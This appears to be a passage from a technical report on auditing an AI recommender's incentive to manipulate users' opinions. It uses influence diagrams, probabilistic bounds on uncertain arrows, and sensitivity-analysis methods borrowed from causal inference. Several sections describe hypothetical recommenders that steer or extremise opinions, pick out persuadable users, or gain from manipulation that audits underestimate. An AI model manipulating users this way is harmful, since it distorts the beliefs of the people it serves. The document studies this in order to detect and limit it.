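The minimum-cut method that finds the smallest number of absences needed to exclude an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ can also find the most probable set of absences. The analyst still has to cut one side of $X$ completely, because in an acyclic diagram any path from the decision to $X$ can be joined to any path from $X$ to utility. Only the costs of the arrows change:

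1. Give each doubtful arrow the cost $-\ln(1-p_e)$ and each drawn arrow an infinite cost.
2. Find the cheapest set of arrows that separates the decision from $X$.
3. Find the cheapest set that separates $X$ from utility.
4. Take the cheaper of the two. If its cost is $C$, all the arrows in it are absent with probability $e^{-C}$.

Standard software solves steps 2 and 3 quickly even on large graphs. The difficulty that makes identification NP-complete does not arise here.

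The answer is a lower bound on the probability that the result holds, because other sets of absences may also be enough.

### The recommender with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst gives a1 (later opinion → ratings) a probability of 0.5, a2 (ratings → preference model) 0.2, and b (later opinion → predicted clicks) 0.05. Arrow c doesn't affect this result.

The arrow from posts to later opinion is certain, so the cut has to come after later opinion. The negative log probabilities of absence sum to 0.051 + 0.223 = 0.274 for b and a2, and to 0.744 for b and a1. The best single absence set is therefore {b, a2}, with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

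The result also holds if a2 is present, as long as a1 and b are absent. If the doubts are independent, the exact probability is

$$(1-0.05)\times(1-0.5\times 0.2) = 0.95\times 0.9 = 0.855.$$

Listing the combinations that exclude the incentive gives the same total.

| a1 | a2 | b | Probability |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Absent | Absent | Absent | 0.380 |
| Present | Absent | Absent | 0.380 |
| Absent | Present | Absent | 0.095 |
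| | | **Total** | **0.855** |

An analyst who solved only the first of the two problems would report 0.38, which is the probability of only one combination, and so would greatly understate the case for the result.

The figure of 0.855 assumes that the arrows the analyst has already justified leaving out are certain to be absent. Two of those arrows also matter for later opinion, the one from later opinion to the preference model and the one from ratings to predicted clicks. If each has a 2% chance of existing, the probability falls to about 0.83.

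### Large diagrams

The recommender calculation is easy because its two overturning sets, {b} and {a1, a2}, share no arrows. In larger diagrams many routes share arrows, so the analyst can't treat them as separate risks and multiply probabilities across them. Checking every combination also becomes impractical, since 30 doubtful arrows have more than a billion combinations.

If the analyst deletes every arrow that isn't on a directed path through $X$, the probability that the diagram admits the incentive is the probability that a route exists from the decision to utility. Calculating this probability is an old problem in the study of networks. Feng, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, note that calculating it exactly is #P-complete even on acyclic graphs, so an efficient exact method is unlikely. They give an efficient randomized algorithm that approximates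 it to within any chosen percentage. They also cite evidence that the probability that *no* route exists is hard to approximate this way, even on acyclic graphs.

The no-incentive result depends on the second probability, that of no route, which is hard to approximate when it is tiny. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because nobody would report a no-incentive result that was almost certainly false. When the result is very likely to hold, the important quantity is the small chance that it fails, and the algorithm can estimate that well.

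Simple simulation is often enough. A computer can include or omit each doubtful arrow at random, test the resulting diagram, and repeat this 10,000 times. The share of diagrams that exclude the incentive has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Simulation also works for the other three incentives, including cases with doubtful information links, where the minimum-cut method does not apply.

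### When the doubts are related

Doubts about one system often have a common source. The same team may have written the retraining job and the evening adjustment, and the same missing documentation may leave both unclear. If the platform is careless about the dates of its data, a1, a2 and b all become more likely. An analyst who misunderstands the data pipeline may also misjudge every arrow in it.

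Dependence between the arrows can make the result more or less likely to hold. If a1 and a2 tend to occur together, the route through ratings is more likely to be complete, so the result is less likely to hold. If b tends to occur when that route is already complete, the failures overlap, so the result is more likely to hold.

Without any assumption about dependence, the analyst can still give a range. After deleting the arrows that aren't on a path through $X$, the probability $q$ that the diagram admits the incentive satisfies

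$$\max_{\text{paths}}\Big[1-\sum_{e \in \text{path}}(1-p_e)\Big]^+ \le\; q \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \min_{\text{cuts}}\sum_{e \in \text{cut}}p_e\Big),$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The left side comes from Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation Robust Influence Maximization*, who study how ideas spread through social networks. They prove that some pattern of dependence reaches this minimum. The right side holds because every route must use at least one arrow from each cut. The standard theorem equating maximum flow with minimum cut shows that this limit is also attainable.

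In the recommender example, the path through b means that the no-incentive result fails with a probability of at least 0.05. The path through a1 and a2 does not raise this minimum, because its own lower bound, 1 − 0.5 − 0.8, is negative and counts as zero. The cut with the lowest total probability, b and a2, gives a maximum of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. The no-incentive result therefore holds with a probability between 0.75 and 0.95. It is 0.75 if a2 exists only when a1 does and never alongside b. It is 0.95 if a1 and a2 are never both present unless b is too.

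Both ends of the range are quick to compute, unlike the exact answer under independence. *Polynomial-time algorithms for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems with structure* (2020) reports a similar finding for whether every machine in a network stays connected. Chen and colleagues also argue for such ranges because it is feasible to estimate the probability of each link separately, but generally not how all the links vary together.

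An analyst who knows why the doubts are related can narrow the full range. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the platform handles data loosely, with the following consequences.

| | Loose handling (20%) | Careful handling (80%) | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a1 present | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| a2 present | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| b present | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| No-incentive result holds | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.826 |

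The overall probability of each arrow is unchanged, and the result's probability falls only from 0.855 to 0.826. But the analyst now knows that the result is nearly certain on a careful platform and probably false on a loose one. Finding out which kind this is would be more useful than refining the estimate for any one arrow.

Sometimes the analyst knows that certain arrows can't all exist. For example, engineers might show that changes in later opinion never reach the preference model, but not find out whether the missing arrow is a1 or a2. Akbari and colleagues extend their method to such constraints. In the recommender example, the constraint would leave only b in doubt and raise the probability to 0.95.

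### Where the probabilities come from

Akbari and colleagues mention that the probabilities can come from expert beliefs or statistical test results. Experts on a deployed system include the engineers who maintain it, and their estimates are easier to check if they give reasons. For a1, the engineers might say that about half of the company's similar products keep collecting ratings after launch.

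The confidence level of a test is not the probability that an arrow is absent. That also depends on how likely the arrow was beforehand and how often the test would have found it. Suppose the engineers start with a probability of 0.5 for a2 and run a test that would detect it 75% of the time, with no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.25}{0.5\times 0.25+0.5} = 0.2.$$

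A test is also less likely to detect a weak effect than a strong one.

Language models are a third source and are easy to query. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six published graphs. The models drew far too many arrows. They wrongly answered yes for 40% of pairs where the influence was only indirect and for 36% of pairs where the true arrow ran the other way. In more than 80% of these errors, the model gave a confidence of at least 80%. Some of the extra arrows may be real, since the published graphs reflect their creators' choices.

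The models also missed real arrows, which matters even to an analyst who draws doubtful arrows by default and might not mind a model that draws too many. In a graph of 186 variables, the models missed just over half of the published arrows on average, so a "no" from such a model is weak evidence that an arrow is absent. None of the 12 models was among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

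*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) combined arrow scores from three commercial language models with graphs learned from data. On 22 of 26 benchmark networks, the combination was more accurate than the better of its two sources. The language models found 60% of the true arrows, compared with 80% for the data-based methods, but got the direction right more often. Kitson and Constantinou warn against reading the scores as true probabilities, because they did not test the calibration. Their prompt also told the models to list only arrows with a probability of at least 0.5. That suits their aim of recovering a graph, but an analyst of incentives would need to change the instruction, because a model that followed it would leave out both a2 and b.

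Asking several models helps less than one might hope. *Step-by-Step Causality* (Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large enough panel of language-model "experts" almost always finds the right relation between two variables, but the proof assumes that the experts' errors are roughly independent. Under that assumption, the paper's formula guarantees 95% accuracy with 55 experts per stage if each expert is wrong 30% of the time and the procedure has four stages.

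Evidence from other tasks makes that assumption doubtful:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
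- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%.

Agreement still carries some information. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, agreement between models or between prompts tracked correctness better than stated confidence did, although the difference was not statistically significant. Disagreement is a good reason to recheck an arrow, but agreement among ten models should count for much less than agreement among ten independent opinions.

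### Whether to report one number

If the analyst reports only a list of conditions, whoever decides whether to launch the recommender has to guess how likely those conditions are. The analyst can usually estimate this better. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, discuss the same issue for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They argue that a probability can help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

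The recommender example supports the first of these points. The table shows how a conclusive check of each arrow would change the result's probability of 0.855, assuming independence.

| Arrow checked | Chance it is absent | Result's probability if absent | Result's probability if present |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| a2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| b | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |

Checking a2 first looks sensible, because it has an 80% chance of raising the probability to 0.95. Checking b is more likely to give a favorable result, but that result would raise the probability less.

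One argument against reporting a single number is that its inputs are uncertain. Barrett and colleagues found credible estimates hard to obtain, and high confidence in a whole argument requires even higher confidence in each part. In a fragment of a safety case with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. A no-incentive result that relies on seven independent absences has the same problem. Redundancy reduces it. If either of two independent absences is enough and each has a probability of 0.9, at least one holds with probability 0.99.

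A single number is also easy to misread. The remaining 14.5% is the probability that the true diagram *admits* an incentive on later opinion. The probability that the recommender actually has this incentive may be much lower. The recommender could also change users' opinions as a side effect, and the probability of that may be much higher than 14.5%.

On balance, the analyst should report a probability, but only together with the range, the estimate for each arrow and the condition the result depends on. For later opinion, the report could say "about 85% if the doubts are independent, and between 75% and 95% however they are related". The estimates aren't precise enough to justify three decimal places.

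The range also shows whether dependence between the doubts affects the decision. If the platform requires a probability of at least 70%, the recommender passes however the doubts are related. If it requires 90%, the engineers need to check or remove an arrow before anyone can rely on the result.

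## How strong an omitted arrow would have to be

An arrow that almost certainly exists may still be too weak to matter. Suppose the engineers find that a1 and a2 both exist, which completes the route through ratings. The no-incentive result on later opinion then fails, but if ratings are a tiny part of the training data, the recommender may gain almost nothing by changing anyone's opinions. Assigning each arrow a probability can't show this, because the probability measures how likely the arrow is to exist, not how strong its effect is.

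Sensitivity analysis means working out how far an assumption must fail before a conclusion changes. *Sensitivity Analysis of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Cinelli, Kumor and colleagues, 2019) recounts an early example from the debate over smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a hidden common cause, such as genes, might explain why smokers got more cancer. Data alone could not refute him. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong such a cause would have to be. Smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so to explain this difference, the hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, which experts found implausible.

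### The E-value

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) reduces this kind of argument to one number, the E-value. It applies to associations measured as a risk ratio, which is the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in another. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden common cause, or confounder, would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, after accounting for the variables the researchers already control for, to explain away the observed association.

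The calculation starts from two strengths. $RR_{EU}$ measures how much more common some level of the confounder is in one treatment group than in the other. $RR_{UD}$ measures how much the risk of the outcome can differ between levels of the confounder. Together they can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most the factor

$$B = \frac{RR_{UD} \times RR_{EU}}{RR_{UD} + RR_{EU} - 1}.$$

VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as babies fed only breast milk, but the researchers had not controlled for smoking. Suppose smoking raises the risk of death fourfold and is twice as common among mothers who don't breastfeed. Then $B = 8/5 = 1.6$, and the true risk ratio could be as low as 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4, so smoking would not explain all of the difference in risk between the two groups.

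To get the E-value, set both strengths to the same number $E$ and find where $B$ equals the observed risk ratio $RR$. This gives $E^2 = RR(2E - 1)$, and so

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

A risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.41. The ratio of 3.9 has an E-value of 7.26, and the lower end of its confidence interval, 1.8, has an E-value of 3.0. For a protective effect, researchers invert the ratio before calculating the E-value. Breastfeeding was associated with a risk ratio of 0.80 for childhood leukaemia, which inverts to 1.25 and gives an E-value of only 1.8.

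A confounder with one association below the E-value can still explain the result if the other is far enough above it. But neither can be smaller than the observed risk ratio, because $B$ never exceeds either association. Cornfield's figure of nine is this minimum. If the hidden cause of smoking and cancer were equally associated with both, each association would have to be about 17.5.

All of this helps someone who claims that an effect exists, but a no-incentive result is the opposite kind of claim. VanderWeele and Ding caution that a small E-value is not evidence that an effect is absent. For studies that find an effect close to zero, they describe a related calculation of how much confounding it would take to hide an effect large enough to matter. If a study finds a risk ratio of 1 and a true ratio of 1.5 would matter, the formula with $RR = 1.5$ gives 2.37. Someone first has to decide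 that 1.5 is large enough to matter, and an analyst of incentives has to make the same kind of decision.

### The robustness value and its benchmarks

In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) give a similar number for linear regression, called the robustness value. They measure a confounder's strength by its partial $R^2$, the share it explains of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained. The robustness value is the partial $R^2$ that a confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

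Anyone with a regression table can calculate it. Divide the t-value of the estimate by the square root of the degrees of freedom to get $f$. A confounder with the same partial $R^2$, written $R$, on both sides removes the whole effect when $R^2/(1-R) = f^2$, where the exponent on $R$ is an ordinary square. Solving for $R$ gives

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

Their example is a survey from Darfur, Sudan, where a government campaign killed an estimated 200,000 people. The regression compares people injured in attacks with others from the same village. The injured held more favourable attitudes to peace, by an estimated 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. The t-value is 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so $f$ is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A confounder would need to explain at least 7.6% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes to make the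 estimate statistically insignificant. One that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the variation in injury to remove the effect.

Is 13.9% a lot? Cinelli and Hazlett answer by comparing the unknown confounder with a variable that the researchers measured. Attackers had little information about individual villagers, but they singled out women for sexual violence, so sex was probably the strongest personal predictor of who got hurt. A confounder as strong as sex would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury. The bias it could cause is

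$$|\text{bias}| = \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{\text{df} \times \frac{0.12 \times 0.01}{1 - 0.01}} \approx 0.023 \times 0.97 \approx 0.022.$$

That would leave 77% of the estimate. A confounder three times as strong as sex would leave 32%, which is still positive but no longer statistically significant.

The comparison depends on the argument that sex was the strongest predictor, and it also needs the right formula. Many researchers had used an informal version, reading the strength of a measured variable straight from the regression that omits the confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett show how this fails with a simulation in which the treatment has no effect and the hidden variable is exactly as strong as the measured one. The regression wrongly estimates an effect of 0.5. The informal comparison implies that adjusting for a confounder as strong as the measured variable would still leave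 an effect of 0.31, when the hidden variable actually accounts for the whole estimate. The comparison fails because omitting the hidden variable also distorts the estimated strength of the measured variable.

### Letting a missing arrow depart from zero

The E-value and the robustness value deal with hidden common causes, which can't affect an instrumental control result. Instrumental-variable studies offer a closer parallel to a doubtful arrow, because they assume that there is no arrow from the instrument to the outcome. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction.

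Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, give methods for drawing conclusions when researchers suspect that the restriction is slightly false. They apply them to the effect of American 401(k) retirement plans on savings, the demand for margarine, and the financial return to schooling. In a linear model, the idea takes one line of algebra. Let $\beta$ be the effect of treatment on outcome, $\pi$ the effect of the instrument on treatment, and $\gamma$ the coefficient on the missing arrow. The instrument's total effect on the outcome is then $\rho = \beta\pi + \gamma$, so

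$$\beta = \frac{\rho - \gamma}{\pi}.$$

The usual analysis sets $\gamma$ to zero, while the relaxed analysis lets it vary over a range that the researchers can defend. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the usual estimate of $\beta$ is 0.4. If $\gamma$ may lie anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, then $\beta$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and $\gamma$ would have to be 0.2 for $\beta$ to be zero. With a weaker instrument, the same range for $\gamma$ gives a wider range for $\beta$. If $\rho = 0.04$ and $\pi = 0.1$, the usual estimate is again 0.4, but the range runs from −0.1 to 0.9.

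Researchers can sometimes estimate $\gamma$ from people whose treatment the instrument doesn't affect, because any effect of the instrument on their outcomes must be direct. Sometimes the data also rule out $\gamma = 0$. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) points out that if no model with the original assumptions can reproduce the data, at least one assumption is false, so researchers have to relax something.

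Cinelli and colleagues extend the approach to linear models of any shape. A missing arrow is a coefficient fixed at zero, and their algorithm looks for a formula that gives the effect of interest when that coefficient takes some other known value. In one of their three-variable examples, two of the variables may share an unmodelled common cause. The estimate can be corrected by knowing any one of three quantities, only one of which is the strength of that common cause. Researchers can therefore build the analysis around whichever quantity they know most about.

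A linear model is a strong assumption about how a person reacts to a post. Duarte (2026) avoids this assumption for variables with a limited number of values in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*. He measures the strength of a missing arrow by $\theta$, the largest share of the population for whom the arrow may have any effect. At $\theta = 0$ the arrow is absent for everyone, and at $\theta = 1$ there is no restriction. A computer then finds the full range of answers consistent with the data for each $\theta$. Duarte's own robustness value is the smallest $\theta$ at which the data no longer determine whether an effect is positive or negative.

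For example, suppose a randomly assigned letter encourages people to join a programme. It raises participation by 40 percentage points and the share with a good outcome by 8 points, and it discourages nobody from joining. If the letter affects the outcome only through the programme, the average effect of the programme on those the letter persuades to join is 0.08/0.40 = 0.20. If the letter may also directly affect the outcomes of up to 3% of people, the effect is at least 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 by Duarte's formulas. The effect must be positive if the letter directly affects fewer than 8% of people.

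This measure suits influence diagrams well, because $\theta$ limits the share of cases in which the claim behind a missing arrow fails.

### A bound on the gain through one variable

The following bound applies these ideas to incentives. It is derived here from the definition of an instrumental control incentive and is not a published result.

Let $X$ be a variable that the agent might want to influence. Two quantities limit what the agent can gain through it:

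- $\varepsilon$, the most that a change of decision can shift the distribution of $X$;
- $\Delta$, the most that expected utility can differ between two values of $X$ when everything else stays the same.

Total variation distance, the unit for $\varepsilon$, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. It is also the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if there are only two opinions, and one choice of posts makes 30% of users hold the extreme one while another makes 80% hold it, the distance is 0.5.

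Now compare the decision $d_0$ that the agent would make anyway with an alternative $d$. As in the definition of the incentive, $d$ acts only through $X$, and everything else follows $d_0$. Write $P_d(x)$ for the probability that $X$ takes the value $x$ under $d$, and $h(x)$ for expected utility when $X$ has that value. Then

$$\text{gain} = \sum_x \left[P_d(x) - P_{d_0}(x)\right] h(x) \;\le\; \varepsilon\Delta.$$

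The inequality holds because changing the decision moves at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability between values of $X$, and moving all the probability from the worst value to the best would raise expected utility by at most $\Delta$. If the arrow into $X$ or the arrow out of it has no effect, $\varepsilon$ or $\Delta$ is zero and so is the gain, which agrees with the graphical test.

Every user's preference can change without changing the overall distribution. Suppose half of all users prefer cats and half prefer dogs, and some set of posts reverses everyone's preference. The split is still half and half, but if utility depends on whether a user's later preference matches the original one, the gain could be large. The analyst should therefore measure $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ among users with the same original opinion, and more generally the same value of anything that affects both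 $X$ and, by another route, utility.

Along a single chain, the bounds on the shifts multiply. If a decision moves the distribution of one variable by at most 0.5, and a change in that variable moves the distribution of the next by at most 0.2, then the decision moves the second distribution by at most 0.1. Each factor has to be the largest possible shift, not the average. Duarte's measure gives such a factor directly, because an arrow that affects at most a share $\theta$ of users can't shift the distribution by more than $\theta$.

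Steering usually means giving up some utility elsewhere. The posts most likely to change a user's opinions are seldom exactly the ones the user would most like to click. Suppose choosing $d$ instead of $d_0$ loses at least $c$ of utility in total through the routes that bypass the change in $X$. The overall change in utility is then at most $\varepsilon\Delta - c$. If $\varepsilon\Delta < c$, this is negative and an optimal agent won't choose $d$. An optimal agent therefore never gives up more than $\varepsilon\Delta$ of its ordinary performance to influence $X$.

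### The recommender with strengths

Suppose arrows a1 and a2 exist and b does not. For illustration, assume these limits:

- posts shift later opinion by at most 0.5;
- later opinion shifts ratings by at most 0.2 (a1);
- ratings shift the preference model by at most 0.1 (a2);
- the score varies by at most 10 predicted clicks from one preference model to another.

The recommender can gain at most $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.1$ predicted clicks by changing opinions. If posts that change opinions lose at least 0.5 clicks because users like them less, the recommender can't gain overall by choosing them.

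The analyst can also work backwards from the gain to the arrow strengths, as the E-value does. Steering becomes worthwhile only if the gain reaches 0.5. With the other two limits unchanged, that requires the strengths of a1 and a2 to multiply to 0.1. If they are equal, each must be about 0.32. If a2 stays at 0.1, a1 must be 1, its maximum, which means that a changed opinion could completely determine the ratings.

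Adding b, the direct arrow from later opinion to predicted clicks, can easily change the answer because it bypasses both weak links. Suppose the evening adjustment lets a user's later opinion change the score by up to 3 clicks. The route through ratings adds at most $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.2$ clicks, so $\Delta$ for later opinion is 3.2 and the gain is at most 1.6.

| Routes present | Largest effect of b on the score | Largest gain through later opinion | Can steering at a cost of 0.5 pay? |
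|---|---:|---:|---|
| a1 and a2 | None | 0.1 | No |
| a1, a2 and b | 0.5 | 0.35 | No |
| a1, a2 and b | 0.8 | 0.5 | Break-even at most |
| a1, a2 and b | 3 | 1.6 | Possibly |

The engineers can keep the evening adjustment as long as they limit its dependence on later opinion to less than 0.8 clicks. They could do this by capping the adjustment, which is simpler than proving that the user's current opinion doesn't affect it at all.

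"Possibly" is the most that the last row can support. The bound is a ceiling, and the true gain may be far lower.

### Why a small gain may not be safe

The comparison with causal inference fails in one respect. A weak confounder could explain only part of the finding that babies fed only formula are 3.9 times as likely to die, but even a weak omitted arrow can make a no-incentive result false, because that result requires a gain of exactly zero. The bound replaces the result with a different claim, that the agent has at most a certain amount to gain.

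That claim protects users only where steering loses clicks. Suppose two posts would get the same number of clicks, but one of them makes users' opinions more extreme, and through ratings this adds a thousandth of a click to the score. An optimal recommender always chooses that post, and the effect on users may be as large as posts can produce. In practice, training may be too noisy to pick up such a small difference, but a system that learns from billions of recommendations might detect it.

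Partial steering can also raise the recommender's utility when full steering would lower it. Let $s$ be the degree of steering, from 0 for none to 1 for the most the recommender can do. Suppose the gain is $0.1s$ and the loss is $0.5s^2$, since small departures from the ideal post barely reduce utility. Full steering would then lower utility by 0.4. But utility is highest at $s = 0.1$, where the recommender gains 0.01 and loses 0.005. If the shift in opinions is proportional to $s$, the posts then shift later opinion by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

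An analyst who compared only the figures for full steering, 0.1 and 0.5, would correctly conclude that full steering isn't worthwhile, but might wrongly infer that the recommender wouldn't steer opinions at all. With smooth costs like these, any gain that grows in proportion to the steering leads to some steering. The analyst should therefore say which decisions the cost $c$ applies to.

### A confounder does not search, but an agent does

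An estimate of $\varepsilon$ from ordinary behaviour is likely to be too low, because if changing opinions raises an agent's utility, the agent will favour the available decisions that change them most effectively. The strength of a confounder doesn't increase in this way. Studying infant deaths, for example, doesn't make smoking more common among mothers who bottle-feed.

Suppose the recommender can choose from 1,000 posts. One shifts later opinion by 0.5, and each of the others shifts it by 0.01. An experiment that showed posts at random would find an average shift of about 0.01. Engineers who tested 100 of the posts separately would have only a 10% chance of including the powerful one. With a1, a2 and the score as before, the gain calculated from the average shift is 0.002 clicks, but the recommender could gain 0.1 by choosing the powerful post.

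The later links in the chain have the same problem. A limit of 0.2 on the effect of opinions on ratings must cover every opinion the recommender could produce, including those no current user holds. An analyst might follow Cinelli and Hazlett in using a measured arrow as a benchmark, for example by assuming that later opinion affects ratings no more strongly than original opinion does. That comparison is risky if the recommender can push users towards views more extreme than any in the original data.

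An agent can also choose whom to influence. Suppose arrow b lets a changed opinion raise the score by 3 clicks, but only 5% of users are open to persuasion. Averaged over all users, the gain is at most 0.15 clicks, which is less than the 0.5 clicks lost by steering. But if the profile shows who the persuadable users are, the recommender can steer only them and gain up to 3 clicks from each. The analyst must therefore estimate $\varepsilon$ separately for each profile that the recommender can observe, because an overall share such as Duarte's $\theta$ could miss the users most at risk.

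One way to get a better estimate is to train a second recommender solely to change opinions, then measure how much it changes them in simulated users or consenting volunteers. This gives only a lower limit, because a more capable system might change opinions more. A more cautious approach is to assume the worst about the links that are hardest to measure. If posts could completely determine later opinion, the first factor would be 1 instead of 0.5, and the gain through ratings would be at most 0.2. That is still below 0.5, so the conclusion about costly steering doesn't depend on how persuasive the recommender is.

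Engineers can also limit a link by design. Suppose the platform uses ratings to train each preference model only if a random draw allows it, which happens 4% of the time. Then a2 can't exceed 0.04, however the training job uses the ratings. The gain is at most $1 \times 1 \times 0.04 \times 10 = 0.4$ clicks, even if posts completely determine opinions and opinions completely determine ratings. The recommender must not be able to predict or influence the draw, since otherwise it could save its steering for the cases where the ratings are used. The limit of 10 clicks also needs a guarantee, which the engineers could provide by capping the score.

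### What routine reporting can hide

VanderWeele and Ding propose that every observational study of cause and effect report an E-value or some other sensitivity analysis. Few studies did so at the time. Cinelli and Hazlett cite a count of papers published in 2017 in three leading political science journals. Of the 64 with a clear causal strategy other than a randomized experiment, only four ran a formal sensitivity analysis. In *Challenges in Statistics*, Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) still list sensitivity analysis among a dozen open challenges, and they name excessive confidence in assumptions as one way causal inference has failed.

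Critics of earlier methods complained mainly that investigators could choose confounder strengths that made their own results look robust, and that the calculations often assumed a single confounder of a simple kind. VanderWeele and Ding call these complaints reasonable and answer them with the E-value, which requires no choices from the investigator and allows confounders of any number or type.

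Because the E-value is this simple, the same number can mean different things in different studies. If two studies of breastfeeding both have an E-value of 2.5, but one controlled for income, education and occupation and the other only for whether the mother went to college, the first is more robust, because fewer plausible confounders remain. An E-value also assumes the worst case, since a confounder with the stated associations could explain the result but might not if it is rare. And it doesn't cover measurement error, biased selection of participants, or researchers who report only their significant results.

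Cinelli and Hazlett add that the E-value is exact for risk ratios and approximate for other measures of effect, whereas their robustness value is exact for linear regression. They present this as a reason to know both measures rather than abandon the E-value.

Cinelli and Hazlett are more critical of another popular measure, a parameter in a method that the economist Emily Oster published in 2019. They show that the parameter depends on how hidden and measured variables relate to the outcome as well as to the treatment, although many researchers read it as comparing only how strongly the two sets determine who gets the treatment. In their example, a hidden variable explains only a quarter as much of the variation in treatment as the measured one, yet the parameter equals 1, which a reader would take to mean that the two are equally important. They quote a published comparison of countries'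 grammar and women's employment that appears to make this mistake.

Neither pair of authors sets a threshold for a good score. VanderWeele and Ding point to the harm done by the conventional 0.05 cut-off for p-values. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that no universal threshold makes sense, since a robustness value of 15% is reassuring only if the researchers know enough about the treatment to rule out confounders of that strength. They also describe a moral hazard in benchmarking, because comparing the unknown confounder with a weak measured variable makes any result look better.

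A figure for $\varepsilon\Delta$ can be abused in the same ways, and probably in worse ones, because a developer usually supplies the numbers and benefits from a low result. An analyst could take $\varepsilon$ from a test of harmless posts, or use a weak arrow as the benchmark. Managers could set a limit on the acceptable gain and keep asking for estimates until one fell below it. Reporting the break-even strengths as well as the estimates makes this harder, because readers can then judge for themselves whether an arrow could be that strong.

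For the recommender with a1 and a2 present, the analyst could add these lines to the report entry on later opinion.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The recommender can gain at most 0.1 predicted clicks by changing later opinion, provided that b is absent |
| Limits used | Posts to opinion 0.5; a1 0.2; a2 0.1; score range 10 |
| Basis for each limit | Search for the most persuasive posts; survey of ratings across opinions; random exclusion of ratings from training; cap on the score |
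| Break-even | At a steering cost of 0.5, a1 and a2 would each need a strength of about 0.32 |
| Worst case for persuasion | If posts fully determine opinion, the gain is at most 0.2 |
| Still possible | Steering that costs the recommender less than it gains, and changes in opinion as a side effect |

These lines replace the no-incentive result in the entry and do not restore it.

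## When drawing every doubtful arrow leaves nothing ruled out

Drawing doubtful arrows by default protects against missed incentives, but each added arrow can also remove a no-incentive result. If an analyst draws enough of them, the results depend only on the order of events, so they would be the same for a careful design and a careless one.

### What the full diagram still rules out

A diagram with every forward arrow drawn admits an instrumental control incentive on every variable after the decision and rules one out only on the variables before it.

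The other three tests also depend only on whether a variable comes before or after the decision. An earlier variable has its own arrow to the utility, and observing other variables can't block that arrow. Its information link is therefore useful, and the minimal reduction keeps it. A later variable has no path back to the decision, so the diagram rules out a response incentive, but the variable may have value of control because it has a path to the utility.

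| Position of the variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | admits | admits | admits | none |
| Between decision and utility | not defined | none | admits | admits |
| Utility | not defined | not defined | admits | admits |

An extra information link can hide an incentive by making another observation useless. This can't happen in the full diagram, because every earlier variable affects the utility directly. A diagram with all the information links but only some of the other arrows can still hide incentives.

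A diagram can give these verdicts well before every possible arrow is drawn. In the recommender example, adding arrows a1 and a2 completes the chain posts → later opinion → ratings → preference model → predicted clicks, which passes through every variable after the decision. The diagram then has 10 of its 21 possible arrows, about the same density as the median graph in the health review by Tennant and colleagues, and it gives the same verdicts as the full diagram on all four tests.

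Larger diagrams lose their no-incentive results faster, because they contain more paths from the decision to the utility. Suppose each possible forward arrow is present with probability one half, independently of the others. If only one variable lies between the decision and the utility, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on it 25% of the time. If nine do, the diagram admits one on the middle variable about 78% of the time. Real arrows aren't random, but the same thing happens whenever an analyst adds variables and is unsure whether arrows connect many of the new pairs.

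### Two designs with one verdict

Everitt and colleagues' diagrams give different incentive results for a recommender rewarded for real clicks and one rewarded for predicted clicks, because the diagram for predicted clicks has no arrow from the user's influenced opinion to the reward.

An auditor who can't confirm that the arrow from influenced opinion to reward is absent will draw it. Both designs' diagrams then contain the path posts → influenced opinion → reward, so a company that spent months separating its reward from users' changing opinions would get the same verdict as one that did nothing.

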